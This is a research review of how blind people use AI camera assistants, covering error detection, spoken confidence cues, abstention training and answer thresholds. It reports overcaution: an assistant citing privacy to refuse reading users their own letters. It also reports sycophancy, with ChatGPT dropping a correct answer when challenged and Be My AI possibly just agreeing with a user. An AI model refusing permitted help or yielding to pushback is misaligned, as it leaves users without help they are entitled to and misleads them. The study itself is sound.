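In about 16% of the diary interactions, the question couldn't be answered from the first photo, compared with one in ten in EgoBlind and VisAssist. Taking more photos solved about two-thirds of these cases. The app gave little help with this, mostly general advice such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit. One participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances, asked how to improve the picture and still couldn't get a readable one. Another took three photos of a razor's box without capturing the instructions.

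Participants nevertheless considered most of their interactions successful. When they typed or dictated up to 60 words, they reported success 83% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 56.6% in the other diary study, because researchers checked each answer in that study. A conversation can succeed after several wrong answers, and a user who doesn't notice an error will count the wrong answer as a success. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found a few cases in which participants accepted wrong answers, typically about complicated layouts such as a microwave's control panel or the knobs on a washing machine.

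People caught errors when the answer conflicted with something they already knew. For example, Be My AI gave February 2024 as the expiry date on a bag of salad, and the user knew the salad couldn't be that old. A date that was wrong by only a few days would have been much harder to catch.

In another case, the assistant gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. When the user asked whether it was actually $69.99, the assistant corrected itself. The researchers could not tell whether it had checked the photo again or just agreed with the user. To the user, this sounds the same as the spray bottle exchange, in which ChatGPT abandoned a correct answer.

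Because the participants chose their own tasks, the study shows where such an app fits into daily life. They used the app mainly in familiar places and when they weren't in a hurry, and several said they wouldn't rely on it to get around. The study can't show how often the answers were right. It also can't show how a typical user talks to the app, because it had only eleven participants and they had been asked to experiment with their wording.

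### What larger surveys add

Karamolegkou and colleagues, who tested models on household videos, also surveyed 106 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Of those surveyed, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider doing so. The question combined these two groups, so the figure doesn't show how many people had tried it.

The figure also isn't specific to blind people. The team selected people whose Prolific profiles listed no vision, but a check question showed that some had no visual impairment. The researchers removed them and describe the remaining 106 as having varying degrees of visual impairment. Their main results don't separate blind people from those with some sight.

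The survey is more useful for the range of problems it identified. Respondents mentioned wrong directions, misidentified objects, missed hazards, and shadows that the AI mistook for obstacles. Many said they had trouble checking whether an answer was correct. Since these are recollections and opinions, they can't show how common each problem is, and people can't report errors they never discovered.

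### Injuries and near misses

The best figures on harm come from a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports results for 290 blind and low-vision people in the US who used AI to describe pictures or videos or to read text. Of these, 61 (21%) said a mistake had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users.

The survey asked about mistakes that had hurt people "or made their life harder", according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts*, an earlier report on the same survey. Under that wording, a wasted afternoon would count. The 21% is the share of users who had ever had such an experience. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on these tools every day, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of any one answer. Sighted people used them much less often, which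 may explain part of the difference between the groups. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two other reasons: blind people can't check the picture themselves, and some use AI for medical or financial information.

The cases that people described were mostly near misses:

- Someone asked how to use a tube of medicine meant for the skin, and the AI replied that they should chew four tablets twice a day.
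- Someone used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader. It gave wrong information that would have led to serious filing mistakes if they had not checked with another person.
- In the Cornell-led diary study, a man asked whether there was any blue mould on his cheese. The assistant said no, but a friend nearby could see some.

The medicine error was easy to notice because people don't chew ointment. In the same diary study, some answers gave the wrong dose, for example 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Either number would sound plausible to someone who didn't know the prescription. The researchers don't report that anyone took a wrong dose.

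A blind or low-vision job applicant in the foundation's survey had to answer questions about images in an automated test and used ChatGPT to find out what the images showed. ChatGPT's descriptions kept changing, and the applicant thought this might have contributed to not getting the job.

None of these studies reports a physical injury. The AI Incident Database's *Blind people* page, in a copy from October 2024, lists a case about faulty accessibility tools on websites, not cameras. The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence that the assistants are safe. Chang's team walked beside the participants and could prevent injuries, and participants in the diary study were told not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. Outside a study, someone who trips has to connect the fall to an earlier answer before they can report it.

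The survey figures also leave out errors that users didn't notice. Disabled users, most of them blind or with low vision, rated AI descriptions of pictures as more accurate than nondisabled users did. They rated captions, which turn speech into text, as less accurate than nondisabled users did. The American Foundation for the Blind takes this as a sign that disabled people find it harder to detect errors in descriptions than in captions. If so, the people most exposed to errors in descriptions are also likely to underreport them.

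## Can a listener tell when a spoken answer is wrong?

In one experiment, blind people used an app to identify groceries they were holding. They missed about half of the app's mistakes and were usually sure of the wrong labels they accepted. Someone asking about a lost object or a car up the road can't check the answer by touch, and the voice sounds much the same whether the model is reading a label or guessing.

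### What speech leaves out

A sighted user can compare an answer with the scene, but a blind user often has only the answer. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people about how they check what AI apps tell them. One had scanned a work document and heard that the paperwork was due by October 1st. The page gave the date as "10/01", meaning 10 January. Someone who saw the digits might have wondered which number was the month, but the spoken date gave no sign that it could be read two ways.

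Speech is also harder to go back over than text. To recheck one word in a long answer, a listener has to replay the answer or ask again, which may produce a different answer, whereas a reader can look back at the word. A screen can also mark doubtful words in colour.

People's voices often reveal doubt. According to the research summarised in *From Delays to Densities* (2024), speakers sound more confident when they talk faster and louder, pause less and let their pitch fall. The same features make synthetic speech sound confident. A synthesiser that keeps the same pace and tone therefore makes a guessed answer sound as certain as one read from the video, and speeding up the speech may make both sound more certain.

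Anders Søgaard, who worked with Karamolegkou on the household video tests, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions get the most confident answers (*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, 2026). The household scores measure only whether answers are correct, so they can't confirm this, but his claim is consistent with the concrete answers that models gave about things not in the video.

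### Checking groceries by hand

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many mistakes people catch. They delivered 15 products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people, including regular and diet cola and two flavours of the same canned drink. Participants picked up a product, photographed it with the researchers' app and heard a label. If the app said "Don't know", they took more photos until it gave one. They then judged whether the label was right and how sure they were. Each person tested every product twice. The app was right 76% of the time.

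| Label and judgement | Average number per person | Sure or very sure |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, accepted | 21.8 | 90% |
| Wrong label, accepted | 3.7 | 84% |
| Wrong label, rejected | 3.2 | 76% |
| Right label, rejected | 0.8 | 40% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors. Their confidence was only a weak sign of whether a label was right. By the averages in the table, about 86% of the labels they accepted with confidence were right, compared with 79% of those they accepted with doubts.

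Touch and sound helped when the products differed. One man could tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes because the broth was more liquid. Regular and diet cola come in cans of the same shape and weight, so handling them doesn't help.

Participants didn't get better at detecting errors with practice. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. They did decide faster in the second round. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, but they probably overestimated their ability, since they didn't know about the errors they had missed.

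The experiment differed from daily life in ways that could have made errors easier or harder to catch. Participants knew to look for errors and had heard the list of 15 possible products. In the interviews, they described 20 cases of a person regularly using a particular app, and in nine of these the person never checked its output. But several products felt nearly identical, which made it unusually hard to notice when the app confused them. Hong and Kacorri expect people to check differently with live video, where they can hear at once what changes when they move the camera, but they didn't test this.

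Sighted people also struggle to notice errors by sound alone. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which blind people noticed 42% of speech recognition errors and sighted people 38%, a difference that was not significant.

### Explaining away a wrong description

People often judge an answer by whether it makes sense, but they can easily make sense of a wrong one. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, gave six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with computer-generated captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that captions could be wrong, and some captions included disclaimers.

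One tweet from Hillary Clinton urged people to prove wrong those who believed the country's best days were over. Its photo showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the system's caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, with a warning that confidence was low. One woman reasoned that an older man on a skateboard would fit the message, and said she would probably have shared the tweet. She had earlier told the researchers that she trusted captions only about half the time and checked photos with her daughter before sharing them.

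Judging answers by their plausibility may work even less well with newer models. The skateboarder was an odd mistake, and it still went unnoticed. Today's models tend to fill gaps with whatever usually appears in such a scene, so a wrong answer such as "next to the kettle" gives a blind listener no reason to doubt it.

Blind and low-vision participants in a diary study by Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024), *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, gave AI descriptions an average trust score of only 2.43 out of 4. But someone who distrusts an app in general can still believe a particular wrong answer, like the woman with the skateboarder.

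### Does it help to say "I could be wrong"?

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each participant judged ten captioned tweets. Half of the wordings stressed that the caption was probably right, as in "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and half stressed that it might be wrong, as in "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong". The researchers also compared percentages with ordinary phrases such as "I'm really confident".

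| Average rating | Wording stresses being right | Wording stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that didn't fit the tweet (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness of captions that didn't fit (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness of captions that fitted (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Stressing the chance of error made people slightly more sceptical of the four captions that didn't fit. This was justified, because all four were at least partly wrong. Percentages and phrases worked equally well. But the system's stated confidence made almost no difference to trust, which averaged 2.0 for captions with high stated confidence and 1.96 for those with low.

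The wording made people rely more on whether a caption fitted the tweet, but a caption that fitted could still be wrong, like one that described two otters as a bear. The stated confidence could also be badly wrong. The system was 98% confident that an alligator on a golf course was a horse, and in one version of the experiment the caption began "There's no way I'm wrong about this." Participants rated trust and helpfulness but didn't have to pick out the wrong captions, so the experiment can't show how many more errors they would have caught.

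### How people check an answer

The people Alharbi's team interviewed checked answers in many different ways. One heard that a package was possibly an ice pop or ice cream bar, but felt the cellophane and recognised corn on the cob. Another shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes. A third used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, then called it and reached the school counsellor. Calling is an especially good check because it doesn't depend on any camera or model.

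A second app can show that something is wrong without showing what the correct answer is. One app mentioned a clock in a room and another mentioned a hat in the same room, and the user couldn't tell whether either was there. Sometimes the second app can't do the task at all. A user who suspected that Be My AI had described a grill's buttons in the wrong order couldn't check with Seeing AI, which reads text, because the buttons were marked with symbols.

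Some people test an app on things they already know. In a familiar bar, one participant noticed that Be My AI was naming brands the bar didn't sell. These tests teach users where an app tends to fail. But what they learn may become outdated because the tools' abilities keep changing, as Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Everyday Uncertainty*. A better way to test whether the camera is working is to ask something the model can't easily guess, such as how many fingers the user is holding up.

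Sighted people can settle many of these doubts. When Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room, a teacher who had never come across one in a staff room asked a colleague, who confirmed it was there. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a survey response from a user who decided to check such readings with a person from then on, after the AI gave instructions to chew tablets for a tube of medicine.

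Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that many use AI for everyday tasks but ask a person about medical, financial or navigation questions. This works only if they know in advance which answers will matter. Checking was also easiest for people who already knew something about the subject, so those who most need the information are the least protected from errors.

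These checks work very differently when the assistant reports keys that aren't there and when it misses a hazard further ahead:

| Check | Keys reported where there are none | Car or drop missed further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Works if the place is within reach and safe to feel | Comes too late |
| Hearing or smell | Little help, since keys lying still make no sound | Can reveal an engine, but not a drop or a very quiet car |
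| Second photo or new angle | Helps if the new view removes what misled the model | Takes time, and the user may not know where to point |
| Second app | Helps if it doesn't make the same mistake | Takes time, and may miss the same thing |
| Sighted person | Works | Works if someone is already watching |
| Question with a known answer | Can test the camera, but not this answer | Can test the camera, but not the path |

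Users can check by touch more easily when the assistant wrongly says an object is present than when it wrongly says the object is absent. If it says where the keys are, the user can reach there, but if it says they aren't in the room, the user has to search the room to check. One participant in Alharbi's study gave finding a dropped item as an example of a task to avoid, because the answer is likely to be wrong and hard to verify. A missed hazard is even harder to catch, because the assistant hasn't said anything for the user to check.

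### Doubt in a fast voice

A voice could signal doubt without adding words, but many blind people speed up their audio. To test whether listeners can still hear that doubt in faster speech, Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia (2024), in *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*, played recordings to 151 visually impaired and 170 sighted people. Six actors each recorded three neutral sentences, such as "He will visit his parents after", once confidently and once doubtfully. Each listener heard all 36 recordings at one of four speeds and rated on a five-point scale how confident the speaker sounded.

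The gap between the two kinds of recording shows how well listeners could tell them apart:

| Speed | Visually impaired: confident | Visually impaired: doubtful | Gap | Sighted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.46 | 1.97 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
| 1.5 times | 3.68 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| 2 times | 3.47 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| 2.5 times | 3.38 | 2.23 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

Visually impaired listeners could still tell doubtful speakers from confident ones at every speed, but doubtful speakers sounded more confident to them at double speed. Listeners who usually sped up their media recognised doubt better than those who didn't, at every speed up to double.

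Some of the loss may come from speech that was hard to follow. Akter and colleagues asked each person to write down one recording, and at double speed only about 43% of the visually impaired listeners got every word right. The recordings were sped-up human voices, not the synthetic speech that screen reader users know well, so the result doesn't establish a limit for synthetic voices. It is still a reason to test spoken expressions of doubt at the speeds people use.

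Nowrin and Vertanen tried a simpler signal for speech recognition. They slowed the voice only when the software's confidence in a result was low. Participants caught 12% more errors than when the voice was slow throughout. If they would otherwise have caught 50 errors in 100, they would now catch 56. They also took 11% less time to listen and decide.

This is good evidence that a cue can improve judgement and save time, but dictation is an easier case because people know what their own message should say. A slower voice prompts them to compare the text with what they said. A blind person who asks where something is and hears a slow "on the counter" has nothing to compare the answer with, so they still need another way to check it.

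### Which cues would be worth hearing?

Major commercial products don't indicate how reliable each answer is, according to a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, reported in *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026). Alharbi and colleagues had noted in 2024 that commercial apps for blind people didn't include confidence ratings. An app may still say "possibly", as with the corn on the cob, but that helps the listener only if the app says it more often when it is wrong.

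Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong, and adds "I'm not sure" to 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Answers with the warning are then wrong 56% of the time (10 of 18), and answers without it 12% of the time (10 of 82), so the user knows which answers to check first. If the assistant instead added the warning to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the user would hear 50 warnings, but they wouldn't help identify the wrong answers, because 20% of answers would be wrong both with and without the warning.

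Blind people disagree about whether they want an app to rate its own accuracy. Some of the people Alharbi's team interviewed thought a low score would save time because they would know to find a sighted reader. One wanted the app to mark which part of a document was uncertain, which would be more useful than a single score for the whole page. A second was too busy to listen to extra information, and a third doubted that an app could measure its own accuracy without the original to compare against. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that participants wanted help with verification mainly when the stakes were high. Giving longer warnings only for high-stakes tasks, such as reading medicine labels, would reduce the extra listening.

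An assistant could also produce several descriptions and point out where they disagree. The second round of Hong and Kacorri's experiment suggests how people might respond. One woman caught an error because the app had called both flavours of the canned drink apricot. But when labels changed between rounds, participants generally became less sure of both right and wrong labels, and they caught no more errors overall. The app didn't point out the disagreements, so a system that did might help more. It would still miss any mistake that appears in every description. Such mistakes are likely when one model produces all the descriptions and makes the same guess each time, based on what a typical kitchen contains.

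Stated reasons are useful mainly when they give the user something to check. A blind man told that his keys are "next to the kettle" can feel for them there. If the reason is that "keys are often kept on counters", he can tell that the answer is a guess. Dey and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind and low-vision people preferred explanations they could question to a single fixed one, but this doesn't show that they catch more errors with explanations they can question.

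Questioning the assistant can also produce a misleading reply. When one of Alharbi's participants asked whether the object in a photo was a hiking pole or a white cane, Be My AI again wrongly called it a hiking pole. It apologised to the user who told it the phone extension was wrong, but ChatGPT also withdrew a correct answer about the spray bottles.

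## Can a system be made to say that it cannot see something?

To a large extent, a system can be made to say that it cannot see something. Models decline unanswerable questions far more often when their instructions include that option, and researchers have trained small models to decline without such instructions. Both methods can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered, so developers have to decide how sure a model should be before it answers and what it should offer the user when it declines.

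### What a good reply contains

Suppose the man looking for his keys has filmed the kitchen table and the worktop to the left of the sink, and the keys are in neither place. The worst reply to "Where are my keys?" is a guess that sounds like an observation, such as "On the counter, next to the kettle." A bare refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't determine that from the video. Please check the counter," is only a little better. He doesn't learn which places the camera has covered, and he can't check the counter by sight.

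A good reply would be, "I haven't seen any keys so far. I've seen the table and the worktop left of the sink, but not the right-hand side. Turn to your right, hold the phone still and ask again."

The opening corrects the assumption that the keys are in view, but doesn't claim that they aren't in the kitchen, because the video can't show that. The reply then lists the places the man can rule out and those left to search. The last sentence gives him a step he can take without sight and includes a reminder to ask again, since most assistants stay silent until someone speaks. At 150 words a minute, the whole reply takes about 14 seconds.

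If the camera has caught something that might be the keys a blind user is looking for, he shouldn't be searching elsewhere. An answer such as "There's something shiny on the table, in front of your mug, but it's too blurred to identify" lets him reach out and feel it.

When a question assumes something false, the answer should correct that first and then give whatever the user was trying to find out. The person who asks the way to the bridge needs to hear that they are already on it. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about yes-or-no questions. "Yes" isn't enough for someone who asks whether there is tactile paving nearby (ground with a raised pattern that people can follow by foot or cane), because they want to know where it is.

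Advice about what to do next can assume sight in less obvious ways. GPT-5's reply about the distant washing machine display included an instruction to centre the black control panel, but a blind person can't see whether it is centred. "Put your free hand on the panel and point the phone at your hand" would be easier to follow. The reply also included a warning about a cable on the floor near the machine, which is useful to someone about to step forward.

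A model's list of the places a video showed can itself be wrong, since a model that can report seeing keys that aren't there can also list a sink that was never filmed. Most experiments test the simpler question of whether the model declines to answer at all.

### Telling the model that it may decline

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the developer's instructions. In their test on household videos, Karamolegkou and colleagues told seven open models to reply "Not enough information" when the video didn't contain the answer. All seven did better on questions about things that were not there, but most still scored no more than 50 out of 100. The two that improved most, MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision, also began giving this reply when the video did contain the answer.

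Some of the improvement may be only in wording, because the instruction gave the models almost the exact phrase the grader was looking for. A model that had correctly replied "No" could gain marks just by rephrasing.

MiniCPM's training on VizWiz, which has many unanswerable questions, might explain why it adopted the reply so readily. But LLaVA-Video was also trained on VizWiz, and without the instruction it did worst of the seven models on questions about absent things.

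Newer results are more encouraging. For ClueProbe, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary instructions with instructions that let the model choose between a direct answer, a hedged guess and a refusal. The last three columns give the results with the second set of instructions.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined: ordinary instructions | Unanswerable, declined: three options | Answer in view, declined | Partial clue, declined | Partial clue, suitable hedged guess |
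|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.9% | 78.0% | 0.3% | 19.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.4% | 86.2% | 0.5% | 34.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.6% | 86.8% | 2.7% | 51.3% | 1.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 5.1% | 73.6% | 9.8% | 31.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.0% | 32.6% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |

When given the three options, the two commercial models declined to answer most of the unanswerable questions and fewer than 1 in 100 of the questions that could be answered from the video. Developers of assistants for blind people have little reason to leave out such an instruction.

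The drawback mainly affects questions whose answer is not shown but can be narrowed down from something visible. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to a finished section, and the question is what work comes next. Under ordinary instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B stated an answer as fact. When given the three options, it refused to answer, even though the finished section makes a good guess possible.

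LLaVA-Video-7B declined almost three-quarters of the unanswerable questions in this test, yet it was among the models that scored 50 or below in the household test, which used a similar instruction. The tests differ in their videos, wording and grading, so a developer can't assume that an instruction that works in one app will work in another. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) avoids this dependence on wording by testing whether models decline without any hint that they may.

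Telling the model that the user is blind helps much less. Xiao and colleagues compared a general instruction with one explaining that a blind person was asking about their own surroundings. The second raised three models' overall EgoBlind scores by 0.8 to 1.2 points. Both instructions allowed "I don't know", so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that permission. On half of the test questions, the team also added a sentence about the kind of help needed, such as navigation. GPT-4o's score rose by 2.8 points, but two open models' scores fell by 1.5 and 2.0.

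### Training on questions without an answer

Training can change how a model responds when its instructions don't mention declining to answer. In *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a training set by changing one detail in a video's description, either an object, one of its attributes or its relation to something else. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question that assumed the changed detail and a reply explaining why it couldn't be answered from the video.

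The researchers trained three open models on 30,000 of these questions and 30,000 ordinary ones, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the target reply. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two replies. They then tested the trained models on 300 questions of each kind.

| Model and method | Unanswerable questions it now declined | Questions it used to get right but now declined | Overall accuracy |
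|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, supervised | 66% | 50% | 47% |
| Video-LLaVA, preference | 59% | 14% | 49% |
| VideoChat2, supervised | 85% | 25% | 51% |
| VideoChat2, preference | 71% | 9% | 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF, supervised | 67% | 10% | 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF, preference | 64% | 8% | 53% |

Before training, overall accuracy was 22% to 25%, because the models got essentially none of the unanswerable questions right. Supervised fine-tuning corrected much of this in Video-LLaVA, but the model then refused half of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With preference training, it refused only 14% of those questions and scored only seven points lower on the unanswerable ones than with supervised fine-tuning. The two methods differed much less for VLM-RLAIF, so the advantage of preference training seems to depend on the model.

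All the unanswerable questions in this training set contain something false. None is about an object that is present but blurred, covered or half out of frame, as often happens in blind people's videos.

Zhang and colleagues' training questions do cover these problems. After being trained to decline whenever the answer wasn't visible, Qwen3-VL-8B refused far more unanswerable questions under ordinary instructions. They also trained versions on the same questions but made the target reply a hedged guess instead of a refusal when a clue narrowed down the answer. One of these versions was trained on both kinds of instruction.

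| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary: unanswerable, declined | Ordinary: answer in view, correct | Three options: answer in view, declined | Three options: partial clue, declined | Three options: partial clue, suitable guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 10.6% | 88.6% | 2.7% | 51.3% | 1.6% |
| Trained to refuse | 74.2% | 92.1% | 15.7% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained to guess from clues | 47.4% | 93.2% | 2.1% | 30.8% | 40.4% |
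| Trained to guess, both instructions | 88.7% | 85.9% | 1.1% | 17.5% | 50.2% |

Training only on refusals did little harm under ordinary instructions, and accuracy on visible answers rose. It did more harm when combined with instructions that also allowed refusal. If 90 of 100 questions had an answer in the video, as in VisAssist, the original model, given the three options, would correctly refuse about 9 of the other 10 and wrongly refuse about 2 of the 90. The refusal-trained model would correctly refuse all 10 but wrongly refuse 14 of the 90, which is one more correct refusal and twelve more wrong ones.

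The version trained to guess with both instructions avoids most of this. Under ordinary instructions, it declined 89% of unanswerable questions, compared with 48% for GPT-6.1 Terra, which is far more capable in other respects. It lost about three points of accuracy on questions whose answers were visible. The benefits of learning to guess also carried over from household clips filmed across a room to first-person clips, which are closer to what a blind user would film.

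Unanswerable "why" questions remained difficult. On the first-person clips, the version that learned to guess from one kind of instruction declined only 41% of them, compared with 94% of other unanswerable questions. A model can nearly always offer a plausible reason, as when two models reported that the escalator was out of service.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should guess when several answers are possible. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) treats such questions as ones to decline, on the grounds that picking one of several equally good answers is unjustified. This is a good reason not to state one of them as fact, but the model could still list the possibilities. "It's tomato soup or chopped tomatoes" gives a blind user something to test by shaking the tin.

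Training on blind people's own videos can raise a model's overall score while making it worse at some kinds of questions. Xiao and colleagues trained three open models on EgoBlind's training clips, which raised their overall scores by 2.9 to 4.7 points. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 29.5% to 53.9% on navigation. But all three models lost 13 to 15 points on tool use, probably because the training set has few questions about tools. These results don't show how much of the overall gain came from unanswerable questions.

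Separate averages for answering and declining can make a model look better than it is. *Dr. No* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal features to make it abstain, reports a stricter measure called dual accuracy. Each question comes in a solvable and an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second. A model that always or never refuses therefore scores zero. To apply this measure to questions about lost keys, researchers could film the same kitchen twice, once with the keys on the table and once without.

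### Checking that each thing is there

Another approach is to check what the question assumes before answering it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly said there was no cat in a video, but named a breed when asked what breed the cat was.

One method used GPT-4 Turbo to break each question into simpler ones about whether the things it mentioned were in the video. If the video model answered "no" to any of these, the system treated the original question as unanswerable. This worked better than using the untrained model alone, but clearly worse than training it. It also produced four times as many questions and cost six times as much to evaluate, partly because another model had to check the additional answers.

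In a live assistant, the extra questions would take time, and the model could get any of them wrong. If a question mentions three things that are all in view and the model recognises each 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will miss at least one of them 14% of the time and refuse a question it could have answered. The method is better suited to "Where are my keys?", which needs only one check. The method also identifies what is missing, so the assistant can say "I can't see any keys" instead of just declining.

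A check of this kind still depends on the model recognizing objects correctly. If it mistakes a bunch of teaspoons for keys, it will pass the check and then describe where the "keys" are.

### Advice on filming again

Gao and colleagues collected filming advice, such as moving the camera slightly to the left, for 17% of the clips in VisAssist. Only about 10% of the clips lack an answer, so some of the advice must concern clips where the answer was already visible. Some volunteers received feedback immediately and filmed again, and the dataset links their clips into a conversation.

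The team then trained four open models to give an answer followed by any filming advice. Qwen2.5-VL did best, with an average of 1.87 out of 5 in Chinese. It had scored 2.37 before training, but the drop doesn't show that training made it worse, because the earlier test compared its replies with the answers alone and the later one compared them with the answers plus the advice.

The combined score also can't show whether the advice was any good, since a model could describe a tin well and still tell the user to move the camera the wrong way. A more useful test would be to have blind people follow the advice and measure how often the next clip contains the answer.

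How specific the advice can be depends on what went wrong. If half of a label is in the frame, the visible half shows which way to move the phone. If the user is searching for keys that have never been in the frame, nothing in the video shows where to point the phone, so the assistant can only guide the user through the areas not yet filmed.

VIABench's proactive warnings include alerts that the camera is blocked or that the picture is otherwise abnormal. GPT-5 scored 25.7 out of 100 on blocked cameras and 42.9 on other abnormal pictures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1 and 63.6. InternVL3.5-8B detected 68% of the blocked cameras in time but scored only 26.4, so its warnings were often poorly worded. An app could probably detect a fully covered lens more reliably by measuring brightness than by relying on the model.

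### How sure should the assistant be?

Whether to answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer, *w* the cost of a wrong one and *a* the cost of declining, such as the time it takes to film again. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it is worth on average *pb* − (1 − *p*)*w*. Declining is worth −*a*. The assistant should therefore answer when

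*pb* − (1 − *p*)*w* > −*a*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*w* − *a*) / (*b* + *w*)

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. The penalties below are made up for illustration, on a scale where the benefit of a right answer is 1.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Cost of declining | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
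|---|---|---|---|
| Which soup is in this tin? | 1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Which platform is my train on? | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| The same, with the train about to leave and nobody to ask | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| What dose does this label give? | 10 | 0.2 | 89% |
| Is the road clear to cross? | 50 | 0.2 | 98% |

In the soup example, an answer that is wrong more often than right can still be worth giving if the worst outcome is opening the wrong tin. The train example shows that how confident a system should be before it answers also depends on the user's situation, which the camera may not reveal.

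For the road, the bar depends on which answer the assistant is about to give, which a single cut-off for all safety questions would ignore. Wrongly telling someone to wait delays them by a few seconds, so a penalty of 1 is more sensible for that mistake, and the bar for "wait" is 40%. The bar for "it's clear" is 98%. If the model puts the chance of a clear road at 90%, and so the chance of an unclear one at 10%, neither answer meets its bar, and the assistant should reply that it can't tell.

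How often an assistant should refuse also depends on how helpful its refusals are. If a refusal gives the user with the soup tin no way forward, a loss of 0.8, the formula's threshold for answering falls to 10%, and almost any guess is better than refusing. If the refusal includes a useful next step and the loss is only 0.2, the threshold goes back up to 40%.

### Confidence has to match accuracy

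The system needs an estimate of *p* to apply this rule. The model can supply one, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If those answers are right only 70% of the time, the assistant will read out doses it should have declined to read.

Ortiz tested whether a system could withhold answers it was unsure of, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about ordinary videos. The model stated its confidence with each answer, and the system discarded answers below a cut-off. On average, the stated confidence was within about two percentage points of the actual accuracy. With almost no cut-off, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. A stricter cut-off reduced the error rate to 9.4%, but the model then answered only 63.7% of the questions.

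Out of 100 questions, the stricter cut-off removed 35 answers, about 17 of them wrong and 18 right. If each right answer has a benefit of 1 and each refusal a penalty of 0.2, the stricter cut-off is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.4. It would therefore help someone reading medicine labels but slightly inconvenience someone sorting tins.

Ortiz then gave the model 6 frames per video instead of 18. Its median confidence stayed at 0.9, and he concludes that confidence doesn't track how much evidence the model has. In his results, though, the original cut-off still worked roughly as it should with fewer frames. It let through only 53.7% of the answers, which kept the error rate at about 9%.

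A video with fewer frames is still different from one in which the object never appears. Most benchmarks use videos that nearly always contain the answer. If developers set the cut-off using such videos, it may let through far too many answers about keys that were never filmed. They would need to check calibration separately on videos without the object.

For the road crossing, even a small error in the confidence estimate can make answering much worse than declining. Suppose the model reports 98% confidence but is right 96% of the time. With the values above, telling the user that the road is clear is then worth 0.96 − 0.04 × 50 = −1.04 on average, about five times worse than declining. Detecting such a gap takes a great deal of testing. In 100 answers, a model that is right 98% of the time makes about 2 mistakes and one that is right 96% of the time makes about 4, a difference that could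 easily be chance. Until a developer has much stronger evidence than 100 answers can provide, the assistant shouldn't tell anyone that a road is clear, however confident the model is.

### The case against frequent refusals

Developers have an incentive to make systems refuse too often, because people may blame them for a wrong answer but rarely for a missing one. The missing answer hurts the user. In the two-week diary study of photo descriptions, the assistant sometimes cited privacy when refusing to read people their own letters. Someone who often hears "I can't tell" may also go back to guessing, which could be less accurate than the answer the assistant withheld.

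There is also an argument from autonomy. Sighted people often act on glimpses and half-read labels, and nobody withholds that partial information from them. Blind adults have the same right to decide which risks to take. They also know things the developer doesn't, such as whether they can smell that the milk is off or whether a neighbour is home to check a letter. A developer who assumes that every mistake would do serious harm makes these decisions for them.

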